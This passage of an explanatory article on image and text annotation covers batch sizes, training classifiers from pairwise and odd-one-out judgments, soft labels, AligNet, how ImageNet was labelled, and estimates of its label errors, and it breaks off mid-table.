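*Setwise Comparison* (Sarkar, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) found a similar benefit when clinicians compared videos of patients with multiple sclerosis so that a computer vision system could learn to assess the patients' movements. Comparing several videos together was faster and gave more consistent results than comparing them in pairs. Larger sets may work especially well for videos, because a clinician who compares pairs may have to rewatch the same video for each new pair.

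### Sorting a batch into groups

An annotator can also sort a whole batch. In *Toward Semantic Image Similarity from Crowdsourced Clustering*, Kleiman, Goldberg and colleagues showed people 20 images and asked them to drag similar ones into four bins. People could leave out an image that resembled none of the others.

Kleiman and colleagues chose 20 images to balance the information in an answer against the effort of giving it. Their choice of four bins was also a compromise. Any two images in the same bin count as more similar to each other than to an image in another bin, so four bins of five images give 1,200 comparisons. Two bins of ten would give 1,800, but would do less to separate images that aren't much alike.

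As with the grids, counting comparisons overstates how useful an answer is. In a simulation with 1,000 colours, 1,200 sorting tasks worked about as well as 84,000 questions asking which of two colours was closer to a third. Each sorting task replaced about 70 of these questions, even though it yielded 1,200 comparisons. At three seconds each, 70 questions would take three and a half minutes. Sorting 20 colours seems likely to take less time than that, but Kleiman and colleagues didn't time it.

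They also found that the choice of images can matter a lot even when the batch size stays the same. In one experiment, about ten people sorted 180 letters printed in 12 fonts, 20 letters at a time. The software used each round of answers to put similar letters together in the next. After 123 sorting tasks, it had assigned all but two letters to the right font, while 123 random batches left about 60% of the letters in the wrong group. One group from the random batches mixed several handwriting fonts, and telling them apart required batches of mostly similar letters.

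A larger batch can help people decide what counts as similar. In an example from Kleiman and colleagues, a photograph of a bridge in London may seem equally similar to one of another London bridge from a different angle and to one of a Paris bridge from the same angle. If the annotator also sees several other pictures of London and Paris, the city becomes the obvious way to group them.

But the same effect can hide the distinction a team wants. In *Crowdclustering*, Gomes, Welinder and colleagues had workers sort 36 images at a time into as many groups as they liked, so each answer covered 630 pairs. When most of the images showed outdoor scenes, workers tended to put kitchens, offices and living rooms in one indoor group. Workers separated the three kinds of room in a second round that used only the images from that group.

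The dog team could have the same trouble. In a batch of Great Danes, poodles and small terriers, workers might reasonably put the Norfolk and Norwich terriers together, and the software would record false matches. A second round with only terriers could sometimes correct this, but workers don't always divide a narrower set as intended. In Gomes and colleagues' experiment, they couldn't agree on how to divide mountain scenes, and they divided highways by the number of cars, which wasn't one of the researchers' categories.

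Gomes and colleagues also point out two limits on batch size. Each image gets smaller as more share the screen. Sorting time grows faster than the number of images, because a worker has to compare each new image with all the existing groups and may rearrange those groups to fit it in.

### Why the best sizes differ

The best number of items to show at once ranges from three words, when the annotator picks one, to about 20 images, when the annotator sorts them. This is mainly because the answers contain different amounts of information. Each extra item in a pick adds less information than the one before, while ranking and sorting involve a decision about every item, so a larger batch can be worth the extra time.

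The layout can affect response time as much as the task does. Ordering four words took an estimated 17.3 seconds in Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' experiment, nearly five times as long as ordering four images in Liang and Grauman's. Reading words, deciding where to put the bar and using a different interface could all contribute to the difference. A clumsy layout favours larger batches if it adds the same few seconds to every question, but smaller ones if it adds time for every item. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that with different response times, the best choice could change from ranking ten words to picking one of two.

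The best batch size is usually smaller when the items are hard to tell apart. Annotators can scan 16 pictures for an obvious difference, but with terriers they may need to check every dog's ears, so the time grows more nearly in proportion to the number of photographs. They also make more mistakes on hard items, so each answer gives less information.

The best batch size depends on what the team wants to minimise. If it pays a fixed price per answer, large batches look cheap because workers aren't paid for the extra time they take. If it pays by the hour, this advantage shrinks. A team that needs to avoid false matches may also prefer a smaller batch than the one with the highest information rate, since one wrong answer about a large group can affect many pairs.

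A short trial would be more reliable than copying a batch size from another project. The dog team could take a few hundred photographs that an expert has already labelled and give batches of four, eight and twelve to different workers. The software should choose the batches as it would in the real job, because random ones would be easier or harder. The best size would be the one that gives the most correctly grouped photographs per hour of work, including time spent finding and fixing mistakes.

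### Batches for language models

When the annotator is a language model, the batch can be much larger. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight low-cost models answer class-label questions about 3,962 tweets, such as whether a tweet was about content moderation, in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the eight, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points when the batch size rose from 1 to 100.

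Unlike a person picking a single item, the model labels every tweet in the batch, so the information grows in proportion to the batch size. Most of the saving comes from sending the instructions and examples once per batch instead of once per tweet. Batches of 25 to 100 cut the cost by more than 80%, and larger batches save little more.

Very large batches were risky for some models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 percentage points in batches of 250 or more tweets, and often returned answers that the software couldn't read. Google's and Alibaba's models lost only three or four points at 1,000 tweets. But several models got better at identifying a tweet's topic in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets helped the models judge the boundaries between topics, much as extra images can help people decide what counts as similar.

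Researchers can also ask several questions about each tweet in the same prompt. With ten questions, seven of the models stayed within 2.2 points of their accuracy with one. With 25, accuracy fell further, by up to 6.1 points for those seven. To test whether the longer prompt caused the drop, Pipal and colleagues replaced the extra questions with background text of the same length. Accuracy returned to its level with four questions, so the number of questions caused the drop. All these results come from short English tweets about one subject, and longer documents may need smaller batches.

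## Do models learn as well from match and outlier answers?

Teams often sort a collection so that they can train a model to classify new items. The simplest way is to finish the sorting first. Once workers have grouped the 1,000 dog photographs and an expert has named the groups, the team can train an ordinary classifier on the resulting class labels. But a team with a million photographs and match answers for only a few of the pairs can't form complete groups, so it has to train the model on the answers themselves.

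### Training on match answers

A classifier gives each photograph a probability for each class, and training on class labels raises the probability of the right class. A match answer doesn't show which class is right, but it can still train the same classifier, because the probability that two photographs match can be calculated from their class probabilities.

That chance is the inner product of the two sets of probabilities: multiply the two probabilities for each class, then add up the results. Suppose there are three breeds, and the model gives photograph A probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and photograph B probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The predicted chance of a match is

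0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. If s is the predicted chance of a match, the loss is −ln s when the worker answers "yes" and −ln(1 − s) when the worker answers "no". Here a "yes" gives a loss of 0.71. If training changes the predicted breed probabilities for both photographs to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the predicted chance of a match rises to 0.815 and the loss falls to 0.20. After a "no", training shifts the predictions for the two photographs towards different breeds.

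The model has to be confident as well as consistent to get a low loss on a matching pair. If it gives both photographs a probability of one third for every breed, the two predictions are identical, but the predicted chance of a match is only one third.

*Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels* (Hsu, Lv and colleagues, 2019) derives this loss and compares it with an earlier one that measured only how far apart the two predictions were. Under the earlier loss, two identical but undecided predictions counted as a perfect match. That may be why deeper networks trained with it got 72% to 81% of the test images wrong on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the new loss, the same networks got 6% to 9% wrong.

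The new loss also did about as well as training on class labels:

| Images | Classes | Network | Errors after training on labels | Errors after training on matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | LeNet | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | VGG16 | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet101 | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | VGG8 | 35.4% | 36.1% |

A network trained this way sorts photographs into classes but can't name the classes, because swapping every photograph's probabilities for the first and second breeds would leave all the inner products the same. Hsu and colleagues used labelled images to find out which output stood for which class. The dog team could ask its expert to look at a few photographs from each output and name the breed, much as the expert names finished groups. With only two classes, the ranking answers that Tate and colleagues combine with match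 answers can also show which output is which class.

The number of outputs doesn't have to equal the number of classes. Hsu and colleagues trained a network to group handwritten characters from 20 alphabets, each with 20 to 47 characters, using another network's predictions in place of human match answers. Accuracy was 83.3% when the network had one output for each character in the alphabet and 80.2% when it had 100 outputs for every alphabet.

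No annotator answered a match question in any of these tests. For the comparison with class labels, the software worked out the match answers from the labels and used every pair in each batch of training images. A batch of 100 images contains 4,950 pairs, so one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images used about 2.5 million answers. Workers could supply the same information by comparing each image with examples of the ten classes, but this would take about 275,000 match answers instead of 50,000 labels. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can learn without class names, but it doesn't show that this reduces human work.

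### When people give the answers

Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2023), in *Deep Clustering with Incomplete Noisy Pairwise Annotations*, used far fewer answers, covering 10,000 random pairs from 10,000 images, or about 0.02% of all possible pairs. Their classifier had less to learn because a model trained without labels had already turned each image into 512 numbers that describe it. When the answers were correct, the classifier got 91% of new images right on STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

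Next they took the answers from imperfect classifiers, so some were wrong, and compared the plain match loss with a version designed to tolerate wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on new STL-10 images.

| Wrong answers | Plain match loss | Error-tolerant version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 89% |
| 8.3% | 80% | 81% |
| 10.3% | 73% | 81% |
| 15.0% | 58% | 81% |

When 15% of the answers were wrong, training with the plain loss gave worse results than using no answers at all. Grouping the training images by their 512 numbers alone put 71% of them in the right class, compared with 56% for the classifier trained with the plain loss.

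The error-tolerant version assumes that annotators mix up particular classes, and it estimates how often from the answers. Suppose annotators mistake 30% of Norfolk terriers for Norwich terriers and 30% of Norwich terriers for Norfolks. They will say "yes" to 58% of the pairs that show two Norfolks and to 42% of the pairs that show one of each. Once the software has estimated these rates, a "yes" about two of these terriers has little effect on training, while a "yes" about two Great Danes still has a large effect. Several sets of classes and error rates could explain the same answers, so the loss includes an extra term that favours solutions that keep the classes well separated.

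Nguyen and colleagues also collected real answers on Mechanical Turk about 8,994 pairs of images from ten ImageNet classes. The workers got 23% of the pairs wrong. If the pairs were random, as in the other tests, someone who always answered "no" would have got only about 10% wrong. Even so, the error-tolerant version got 94% of new images right. On the training images, it got 95% right, while grouping the images without any answers got 84% right, so using the workers' answers removed about two-thirds of the errors.

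This is the best evidence that a model can learn from match answers given by real people, but it comes from only ten easily distinguished classes. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that the plain loss can recover the true classes if each class has at least one item that clearly belongs to no other. Their guarantee requires far more answers than they used. For n images in k classes, it requires on the order of (n/k)² answers, or a million for 10,000 images in ten classes.

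They compared several ways of using match answers, but didn't compare match answers with class labels. With ten equally common classes, 10,000 answers about random pairs give at most 4,700 bits, about as much as 1,400 labels. If choosing from ten class names takes about five seconds, as Gwon and colleagues' timings suggest, each match answer would have to take 0.7 seconds to provide information as quickly as labels do.

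### Getting more out of existing labels

The two networks in Bain and colleagues' experiment had the same internal structure. One sorted single images into ten classes, and the other took two images and predicted whether they belonged to the same class. To classify a new image, the second network has to compare it with reference images whose classes are known. It therefore needs class labels even after training, unlike Hsu and colleagues' network, which needs them only to name its outputs.

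On STL-10, same-or-different training was more accurate than the ten-way classifier with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labelled images, but there was no significant difference with 100. The size of the gain is less clear because the paper's figures conflict. The gain is up to 5.2% in the abstract, but in the discussion it averages 5.3% and peaks at 8.3%. The peak is at 500 images in the discussion and at 2,000 in the results section.

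The software can make 124,750 pairs from 500 labelled images and work out the right answer for each. The method therefore makes better use of existing labels but doesn't make annotation cheaper.

Bain and colleagues also trained a network to predict which of two faces is older, and then estimated a person's age by comparing their face with reference faces of known age. With only 100 labelled faces, the average error was 13.9 years, compared with 22.6 for a network trained to predict ages directly. With 19,708 faces, the comparison method's error fell to 3.64 years, slightly better than the previous record of 3.70. But the reference faces for that result included the other 3,999 test faces with their true ages, which a model in ordinary use wouldn't have.

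*Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method with outlier questions. It trains classifiers on sets of three images, two from one class and one from another. The method adds up the network's separate outputs for the three images and uses the class of the matching pair as the training target. After training, the network classifies single images in the usual way.

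Averaged over training sets of different sizes, this raised accuracy from 32.7% to 35.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 55.8% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10. When three of CIFAR-10's ten classes made up 90% of the training images, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 45.0%. Almost all of that gain came from showing the network every class equally often, since ordinary training with the same balancing reached 44.7%. The new method also made the networks less overconfident, so their predicted probabilities were usually closer to how often they were right.

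These sets also came from class labels, which human outlier answers couldn't simply replace. A worker who picks the beagle from two poodles and a beagle shows that the other two dogs match, but doesn't provide the training target, "poodle".

### What a more detailed label is worth

Asking for more detail about each item can also give a model more information. A hard label names one class, such as "dog", while a soft label spreads probability over several, such as 70% dog, 20% wolf and 10% coyote. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of label by counting what each shows about similarity.

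Their unit is a triplet constraint, a statement that one thing is closer to a second than to a third. If a photograph has the hard label "poodle", it is closer to a typical poodle than to a typical beagle, and closer to a typical poodle than a photograph of a beagle is. With n items spread evenly over k classes, the totals are:

- **Hard labels:** n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k) constraints
- **Soft labels:** kn(k + n − 2)/2 constraints

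For the dog team's 1,000 photographs and 100 breeds, hard labels give about 1.1 million constraints and soft labels about 55 million. There are 664 million possible comparisons among the photographs and the typical dogs of each breed, so hard labels determine 0.16% of them and soft labels 8.3%.

These counts are useful for comparing kinds of label, but they greatly understate how informative outlier answers are. An outlier pick from three photographs gives two constraints, because it means the remaining two photographs are more alike than either is to the outlier. A hard label for one of the dogs gives over 1,000 constraints, but most of them follow from the others. Measured in bits, the label gives only about four times the most a pick could give.

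Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a soft label costs k times as much as a hard one, where k is the number of classes, because the annotator has to consider every class. With many classes, a soft label gives about k/2 times as many constraints as a hard label, so soft labels give about half as many constraints for the same money. They can still be worth buying when a team has too few items to get more information by labelling others.

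In the paper's cost-benefit curves, soft labels are at least about as good as hard labels when there are few items or few classes. As both numbers grow, hard labels become the better choice for teams that care most about cost, while soft labels remain better for teams that care most about performance. In simulations, having annotators give probabilities for only the few most relevant classes often worked better than either.

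Sucholutsky and colleagues then trained image classifiers on more than a million human annotations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some of the soft labels were averages of about 50 people's hard labels. Others came from people who rated how well each of the ten classes described an image. For comparison, the researchers also softened hard labels by formula, giving every wrong class the same small probability. The table shows the classifiers' cross-entropy, a measure of error, after training on small samples. A classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30.

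| Training labels | 80 images per class | 8 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Average of about 50 people's labels | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| People's ratings of all ten classes | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Hard labels softened by formula | 1.71 | 2.13 |

Soft labels helped, but the formula provided most of the benefit without any extra annotation. With eight images per class, all the classifiers were only slightly better than guessing. The human soft labels had a clearer advantage over hard labels on images very different from the training images. Hard labels are probably enough for a large collection with few classes if the new images are much like the old ones.

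### Training vision models on odd-one-out judgments

Outlier judgments based on general resemblance can't train a classifier on their own, because they don't refer to classes. But they can change how a model represents images. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar lists count as similar. In one ordinary model, lizards were close to some plants and fruits, apparently because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar.

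Muttenthaler and colleagues developed a way to correct this, called AligNet, and published the final version in *Nature* in November 2025. It has five steps:

1. **Collect human judgments.** The researchers used the 4.7 million existing THINGS judgments. Each records only one person's pick, so they fitted a statistical model to estimate how a larger group would divide among the three objects.
2. **Fit a teacher.** They took SigLIP, a model trained on images with accompanying text, and adjusted its lists of numbers with a single linear transformation to fit the human judgments. The share of human picks it predicted rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. The limit is about 66.7%, because people often disagree.
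3. **Choose new triplets.** Software used the teacher to divide ImageNet's 1.28 million training images into 500 clusters, then drew 10 million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
4. **Generate judgments.** For each triplet, the teacher gives a probability that each image is the outlier.
5. **Fine-tune other models.** Training adjusts each "student" model until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. A penalty on large changes helps the student keep what it has already learned.

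The probabilities in steps 4 and 5 come from the similarities between pairs. Suppose a triplet shows a lizard, a dog and a fern, with similarity scores of 2 for lizard and dog, 1 for lizard and fern, and 0 for dog and fern. The software raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get a probability for each pair. That is also the probability that the item left out of the pair is the outlier, which is 67% for the fern, 24% for the dog and 9% for the lizard. These percentages give a student more information than a single pick because they show how close the decision is.

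The largest improvement was on triplets from three broadly different categories. The original models agreed with the majority of human judges on 36% to 57% of these, and the fine-tuned models on 66% to 69%. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the fine-tuned models predicted the typical answer better than one person did. Fine-tuning also made the models' uncertainty more like people's, raising its correlation with the time people took to answer these questions from almost zero to about 0.5.

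Fine-tuning also helped with ordinary classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the models one labelled image per class and tested them on ten image collections, including photographs of birds, flowers and pets. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases, and one model's accuracy on the pet photographs rose 2.7-fold. On a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy improved by up to 9.5 percentage points.

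These gains came from using outlier judgments in addition to labels. The models had already learned from huge collections of images, and they still needed labelled examples for each new task. The experiments also don't compare collecting the judgments with spending the same amount of time on labelling. But one set of judgments about 1,854 objects improved many models on many tasks, so the judgments don't have to be collected again for every project.

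Agreement with people about broad similarities may also make models easier for people to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that the two were related, while accuracy on standard tasks was not related to interpretability. Six models are too few to show that the agreement makes models easier to interpret.

### Similarity depends on context

AligNet gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, but people's judgments change with what else they see. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With no other context, the dog could be the outlier because the other two are vehicles. For someone who also sees a picture of a deer, the outlier is the canoe because the dog and cart pictures both contain animals.

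Their model weights each feature according to the context image. In a simplified version with two features, animal and vehicle, the dog scores 1 and 0, the canoe 0 and 1, and the cart 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying the scores for each feature and adding the products gives the cart a similarity of 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the outlier. If the deer image doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the outlier.

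Born and colleagues trained the model on about a million triplets and tested it on vision models with and without AligNet's fine-tuning. The table shows how often each version picked the same outlier as people.

| Vision model | No further training | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
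| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Adding context improved every model by 7 to 10 percentage points. Once SigLIP had learned from the triplets with context, AligNet's fine-tuning made almost no further difference, but it still added 13 points for ViT, a classifier trained on labelled images.

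Some of the improvement from context may come from how the researchers built the triplets. Participants in the original experiment saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to the one in the middle. Born and colleagues inferred the outliers from these choices by combining the two chosen images with each of the six unchosen images in turn and counting the unchosen image as the outlier. A model could therefore do well by picking the image least like the one in the middle, and the paper doesn't report how well that rule works.

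The two chosen images may not resemble each other. Someone who sees a horse-drawn cart in the middle might choose a horse and a wagon, and if the unchosen image is a cow, the cow would be the outlier in the data. Most people asked directly to pick the outlier from those three would probably pick the wagon.

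## ImageNet: search first, then filter

Many of these training experiments relied on existing class labels. ImageNet's own labels came from filter questions about images that search engines had found, so the workers never chose a class themselves. The procedure, as Deng, Dong and colleagues describe it in *ImageNet* (2009), has five steps:

1. **Choose a class.** The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. "Husky", for example, comes under "working dog".
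2. **Search for candidates.** Software sends the class name and its synonyms to several search engines. Each engine limits the number of results, so the software also tries longer queries, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and repeats the search in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
3. **Show workers a set of candidates.** Mechanical Turk workers see the images with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia. They select every image that contains the object, even if it is partly hidden or other things are in the picture.
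4. **Test how reliable the votes are.** At least ten workers vote on each image in a first sample. The software uses these votes to estimate how likely an image is to be right after any combination of "yes" and "no".
5. **Vote on the rest.** Workers vote on each remaining image until the estimate reaches a set threshold. The number of votes this takes depends on the class.

The table shows the estimates for an easy class and a hard one.

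| Votes | Chance that a "cat" image is right | Chance that a "Burmese cat" image is right |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |
| Two no | 2% | 12% |

By 2009 the collection had 3.2 million images in 5,247 classes. The searches had returned more than 10,000 different candidate images per class on average, so about 6% of them ended up in the collection.

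### What the search contributed

Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search at around 10%, a figure from work on an earlier collection called Tiny Images. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2020) found that 10% to 50% of their results from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, were correct, depending on the class.

A yes/no question is worthwhile even if only 10% of the candidate images are right, because each answer then gives about 0.47 bits. If workers saw random images from 1,000 equally common classes, only one in 1,000 would be right, and each answer would give about 0.011 bits.

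That is a 41-fold difference. The practical benefit was even larger, because the ImageNet team wanted correct images and had little use for a "no", and search results contain 100 times as many correct images as a random pile would. Much of this information came from people who had already named what was in the images. On Flickr, for instance, a search for "whippet" finds photographs that their owners tagged with that word.

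The method also depends on being able to throw images away. If a candidate for "whippet" shows a greyhound, the ImageNet team can discard it and look at the next one. The dog team has to find the breed of every photograph in its pile, so it can't discard any.

Even with search, the job was too big for a university laboratory. Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) recall their early estimate in *Where have we been?*, which assumed 40,000 classes, 10,000 candidate images per class and three checks per image. At two images per second, one person would have needed 19 years without a break. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries did the checking.

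To test whether the checking is necessary, Yilmaz and Heckel trained a network on 1.45 million unchecked Flickr images from 100 ImageNet classes, and stopped before it began to memorise the wrong labels. It got 10.6% of the test images wrong, compared with 15% for the same kind of network trained on ImageNet's 130,000 checked images of those classes.

The unchecked set was 11 times as large, so even if only 10% of its labels were right, it would contain slightly more correctly labeled images than the checked set. Yilmaz and Heckel also chose classes that don't overlap much in meaning, and they report that the method does badly on classes that do. They still needed checked images to measure the errors.

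### What the checking costs

In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) repeated the Mechanical Turk step for the 1.28 million training images in the most widely used version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They mixed these images with three times as many new candidates from Flickr. Each task had ten pages of 48 images and paid $1.50, or about a third of a cent per image.

The median task took nine minutes, which is 1.1 seconds per image. In a pilot study, workers took about two minutes per page, or 2.5 seconds per image. The table uses the faster time and assumes one vote per image and no mistakes.

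| Candidates that are right | Bits per answer | Images shown per correct one | Time per correct image | Pay per correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1,000 | 19 minutes | $3.13 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 11 seconds | 3.1 cents |
| 25% | 0.81 | 4 | 4.5 seconds | 1.3 cents |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 2.3 seconds | 0.6 cents |

If 10% of the candidates are right, finding a correct image takes 11 seconds, or 25 at the slower speed. Both are well below the estimated minute or so it takes to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. But ten votes on every candidate would raise the 11 seconds to almost two minutes. Stopping early on the easy images therefore matters, because most candidates are wrong, and for a class like "cat" two "no" votes are enough to rule out most of the wrong ones.

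One vote per image is not enough. Workers selected only 71.8% of the original ImageNet images the first time. When Han and colleagues showed the rejected images again, workers selected 53% of them, so many first rejections were probably oversights or borderline cases. The project cost about $24,000 including Amazon's fee, and ten votes per image would have cost about $240,000.

### How the search engine chose the labels

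As with match questions, more votes don't help if most workers make the same mistake. Suppose a search for "Norfolk terrier" returns 80 Norfolks and 20 Norwich terriers, and workers accept 95% of the Norfolks and 80% of the Norwiches. After one vote per image, 17% of the accepted photographs show the wrong breed. A majority vote of five raises this to 19%, because the majority accepts nearly every photograph of either breed.

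If a search for "Norwich terrier" had returned the same 20 Norwich terriers, workers would have accepted most of them under that name too, so in both cases the label comes from the search query.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested whether this happens. They took 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to test models. For each image, they combined the ImageNet label with the five likeliest classes according to each of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels. They then asked two kinds of question:

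- **Filter questions.** Workers saw one class definition and a grid of 48 images, and selected the images that contained the class. Each image appeared in a separate grid for each of its possible labels. Nine workers answered each grid for 20 cents each.
- **Choosing among labels.** Other workers saw one image with a short list of the most plausible labels. They chose one label for each object and said which object was the main one. Nine workers answered for each image, at 8 cents each. Only the 6,761 images with at least one plausible alternative to the ImageNet label went through this step.

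For nearly 40% of the images, workers answering the filter questions selected another label at least as often as ImageNet's. They sometimes accepted as many as ten classes for an image they thought showed a single object. When workers had to choose among the labels instead, far fewer labels got support from at least two workers.

Part of that drop comes from the instructions, since each worker could give an object only one label. Choosing between labels does show workers which distinctions matter. Someone who sees only the label "rifle" has no reason to reject a picture of an assault rifle, which is a separate class in ImageNet. But choosing doesn't make workers experts, and they may still agree on the wrong breed.

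Some mistakes came from the question itself. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", and the Wikipedia links that workers saw for the two overlapped. For some pairs of classes that workers couldn't tell apart, no model did much better than chance either. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the search results for these pairs were already mixed and that the workers couldn't separate them.

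Filter questions also don't show which object a picture is mainly about. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these 2,156 images, most workers thought the main object wasn't the one in the ImageNet label. A picture of a soldier might have the label "pickelhaube", a kind of spiked helmet, though people would be more likely to say "military uniform".

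A worker earned 8 cents for choosing an image's labels, about 19 times the 0.4 cents for checking one image in a grid. It would be cheaper to use filter questions to remove the obviously wrong images, then ask people to choose labels only where two classes are easy to confuse.

### How many labels are wrong

Early checks found very few errors. Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people check images from 80 classes, and 99.7% of the labels passed. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports five errors in 1,500 images from the test set, so about 99.7% of those labels were also correct.

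In the latest re-labelling, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues found far more problems than earlier efforts had. They estimate that about 12% of the original labels on the 50,000 validation images are wrong. A third of the images need more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) puts the share of images with no correct class at about 5%, based on 625 of the classes.

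A likely reason for the gap is that a person who checks one label at a time tends to accept any plausible label. Different images don't explain it, because the test and validation images came from the same pool. For example, one validation image had the label "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", an American snake that looks almost identical.

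Unlike the original crowd, the seven annotators trained first, studied related classes together, and drew a box around every object that a person would notice straight away. They could ask questions and revise the class definitions as they went. For each image, the software showed 20 suggestions from a model to help them remember the 1,000 classes.

Those suggestions may have influenced the new labels, much as search results influenced the old ones. The annotators weren't wildlife experts either. In an earlier case study on difficult images, they reconsidered their labels wherever the language model GPT-4o gave a different answer, and they accepted or added its answer about half the time.

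The error rate depends on who does the re-labelling. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared Volkov and colleagues' labels with ReaL, an earlier set made by asking people to accept or reject classes that models had proposed. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of images according to Volkov and colleagues' labels and for 15.7% according to ReaL. But the two sets match on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. This implies that the original label is wrong under both sets for only about 6% of images, and under at least one set for about 20%.

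Guo also found a quick way to locate errors. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one test got wrong, 61% were mislabeled. Rechecking only these images, less than 4% of the total, would find about a fifth of the errors. The result is also a warning for active learning, because the images that are hardest for models to classify may simply be mislabeled.

### Asking about groups of classes

A yearly competition based on ImageNet later tested whether models could find every object in a picture, so the organisers had to know which of 200 kinds of object each image contained. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that asking about all 200 kinds for each of 60,000 images would take 80 times as much work as checking one label on each of 150,000 images.

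Workers first answered questions about groups. If a worker says an image contains no animal, the software can fill in "no" for cats, dogs and every other animal. If the worker says "yes", narrower questions follow, such as "Is there a mammal?" and then "Is there a cat?"

Deng, Russakovsky and colleagues, in *Scalable Multi-label Annotation*, developed a way to choose the best question. If a group contains s of the objects and a share q of the images shows at least one of them, the question fills in s(1 − q) labels on average. The software divides this by the time needed for a reliable answer, including any repeats. These were the best opening questions:

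| Question: is there a… | Labels filled in | Seconds | Labels per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal with claws or fingers | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Living organism | 24.8 | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| Mammal | 17.6 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Creature without legs | 5.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Land animal or bird | 20.8 | 9.5 | 2.2 |

The broadest question fills in the most labels but isn't the most efficient, because it takes more than twice as long as the one about claws or fingers. Some groups are also hard to judge, so questions about "school supplies" or "things used to open cans/bottles" took up to three times as long as simple ones such as "Is there a ball?"

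In simulations based on real workers' speed and mistakes, group questions cut the working time for 20,000 images by a factor of about four to six. More than 99% of the labels were right, but answering "no" for all 200 objects would also be 99% right for an image that contains two of them. The F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false reports, was 77 out of 100 with the fourfold reduction in time and 61 with the sixfold one. Asking about every object separately scored slightly lower in both cases, so the group questions themselves didn't reduce the quality.

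A wrong "no" early in the search does more damage than a wrong "yes". If a worker overlooks a small cat and says the image contains no animal, nobody will be asked about cats. A wrong "yes" only leads to a few unnecessary questions. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore preferred broad, clear groups to clever ones such as "an animal that can climb trees". They found that writing the questions took surprisingly long.

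### Answering too fast to be careful

Another way to save time is to let workers make mistakes and correct them afterwards. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that shows workers ten images per second and has them press a key when they see, for example, a dog. By the time they press it, a later image is usually on screen. In tests with coloured dots, people reacted 378 milliseconds late on average, so at this speed the right image is probably about four images before the one on screen.

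One worker's key presses can't show exactly which image was the dog, so the software gives some probability to each image shown around the likely moment. Other workers see the same images in different random orders, which gives the dog different neighbours each time. When the software combines the results, the dog's probability rises well above that of the images that appeared near it.

The table compares this with three workers answering at their own pace. Precision is the share of selected images that are correct, and recall is the share of correct images that the workers select.

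| Method | Total seconds per image | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers at their own pace | 5.1 | 97% | 96% |
| Five workers at ten images per second | 0.5 | 97% | 81% |

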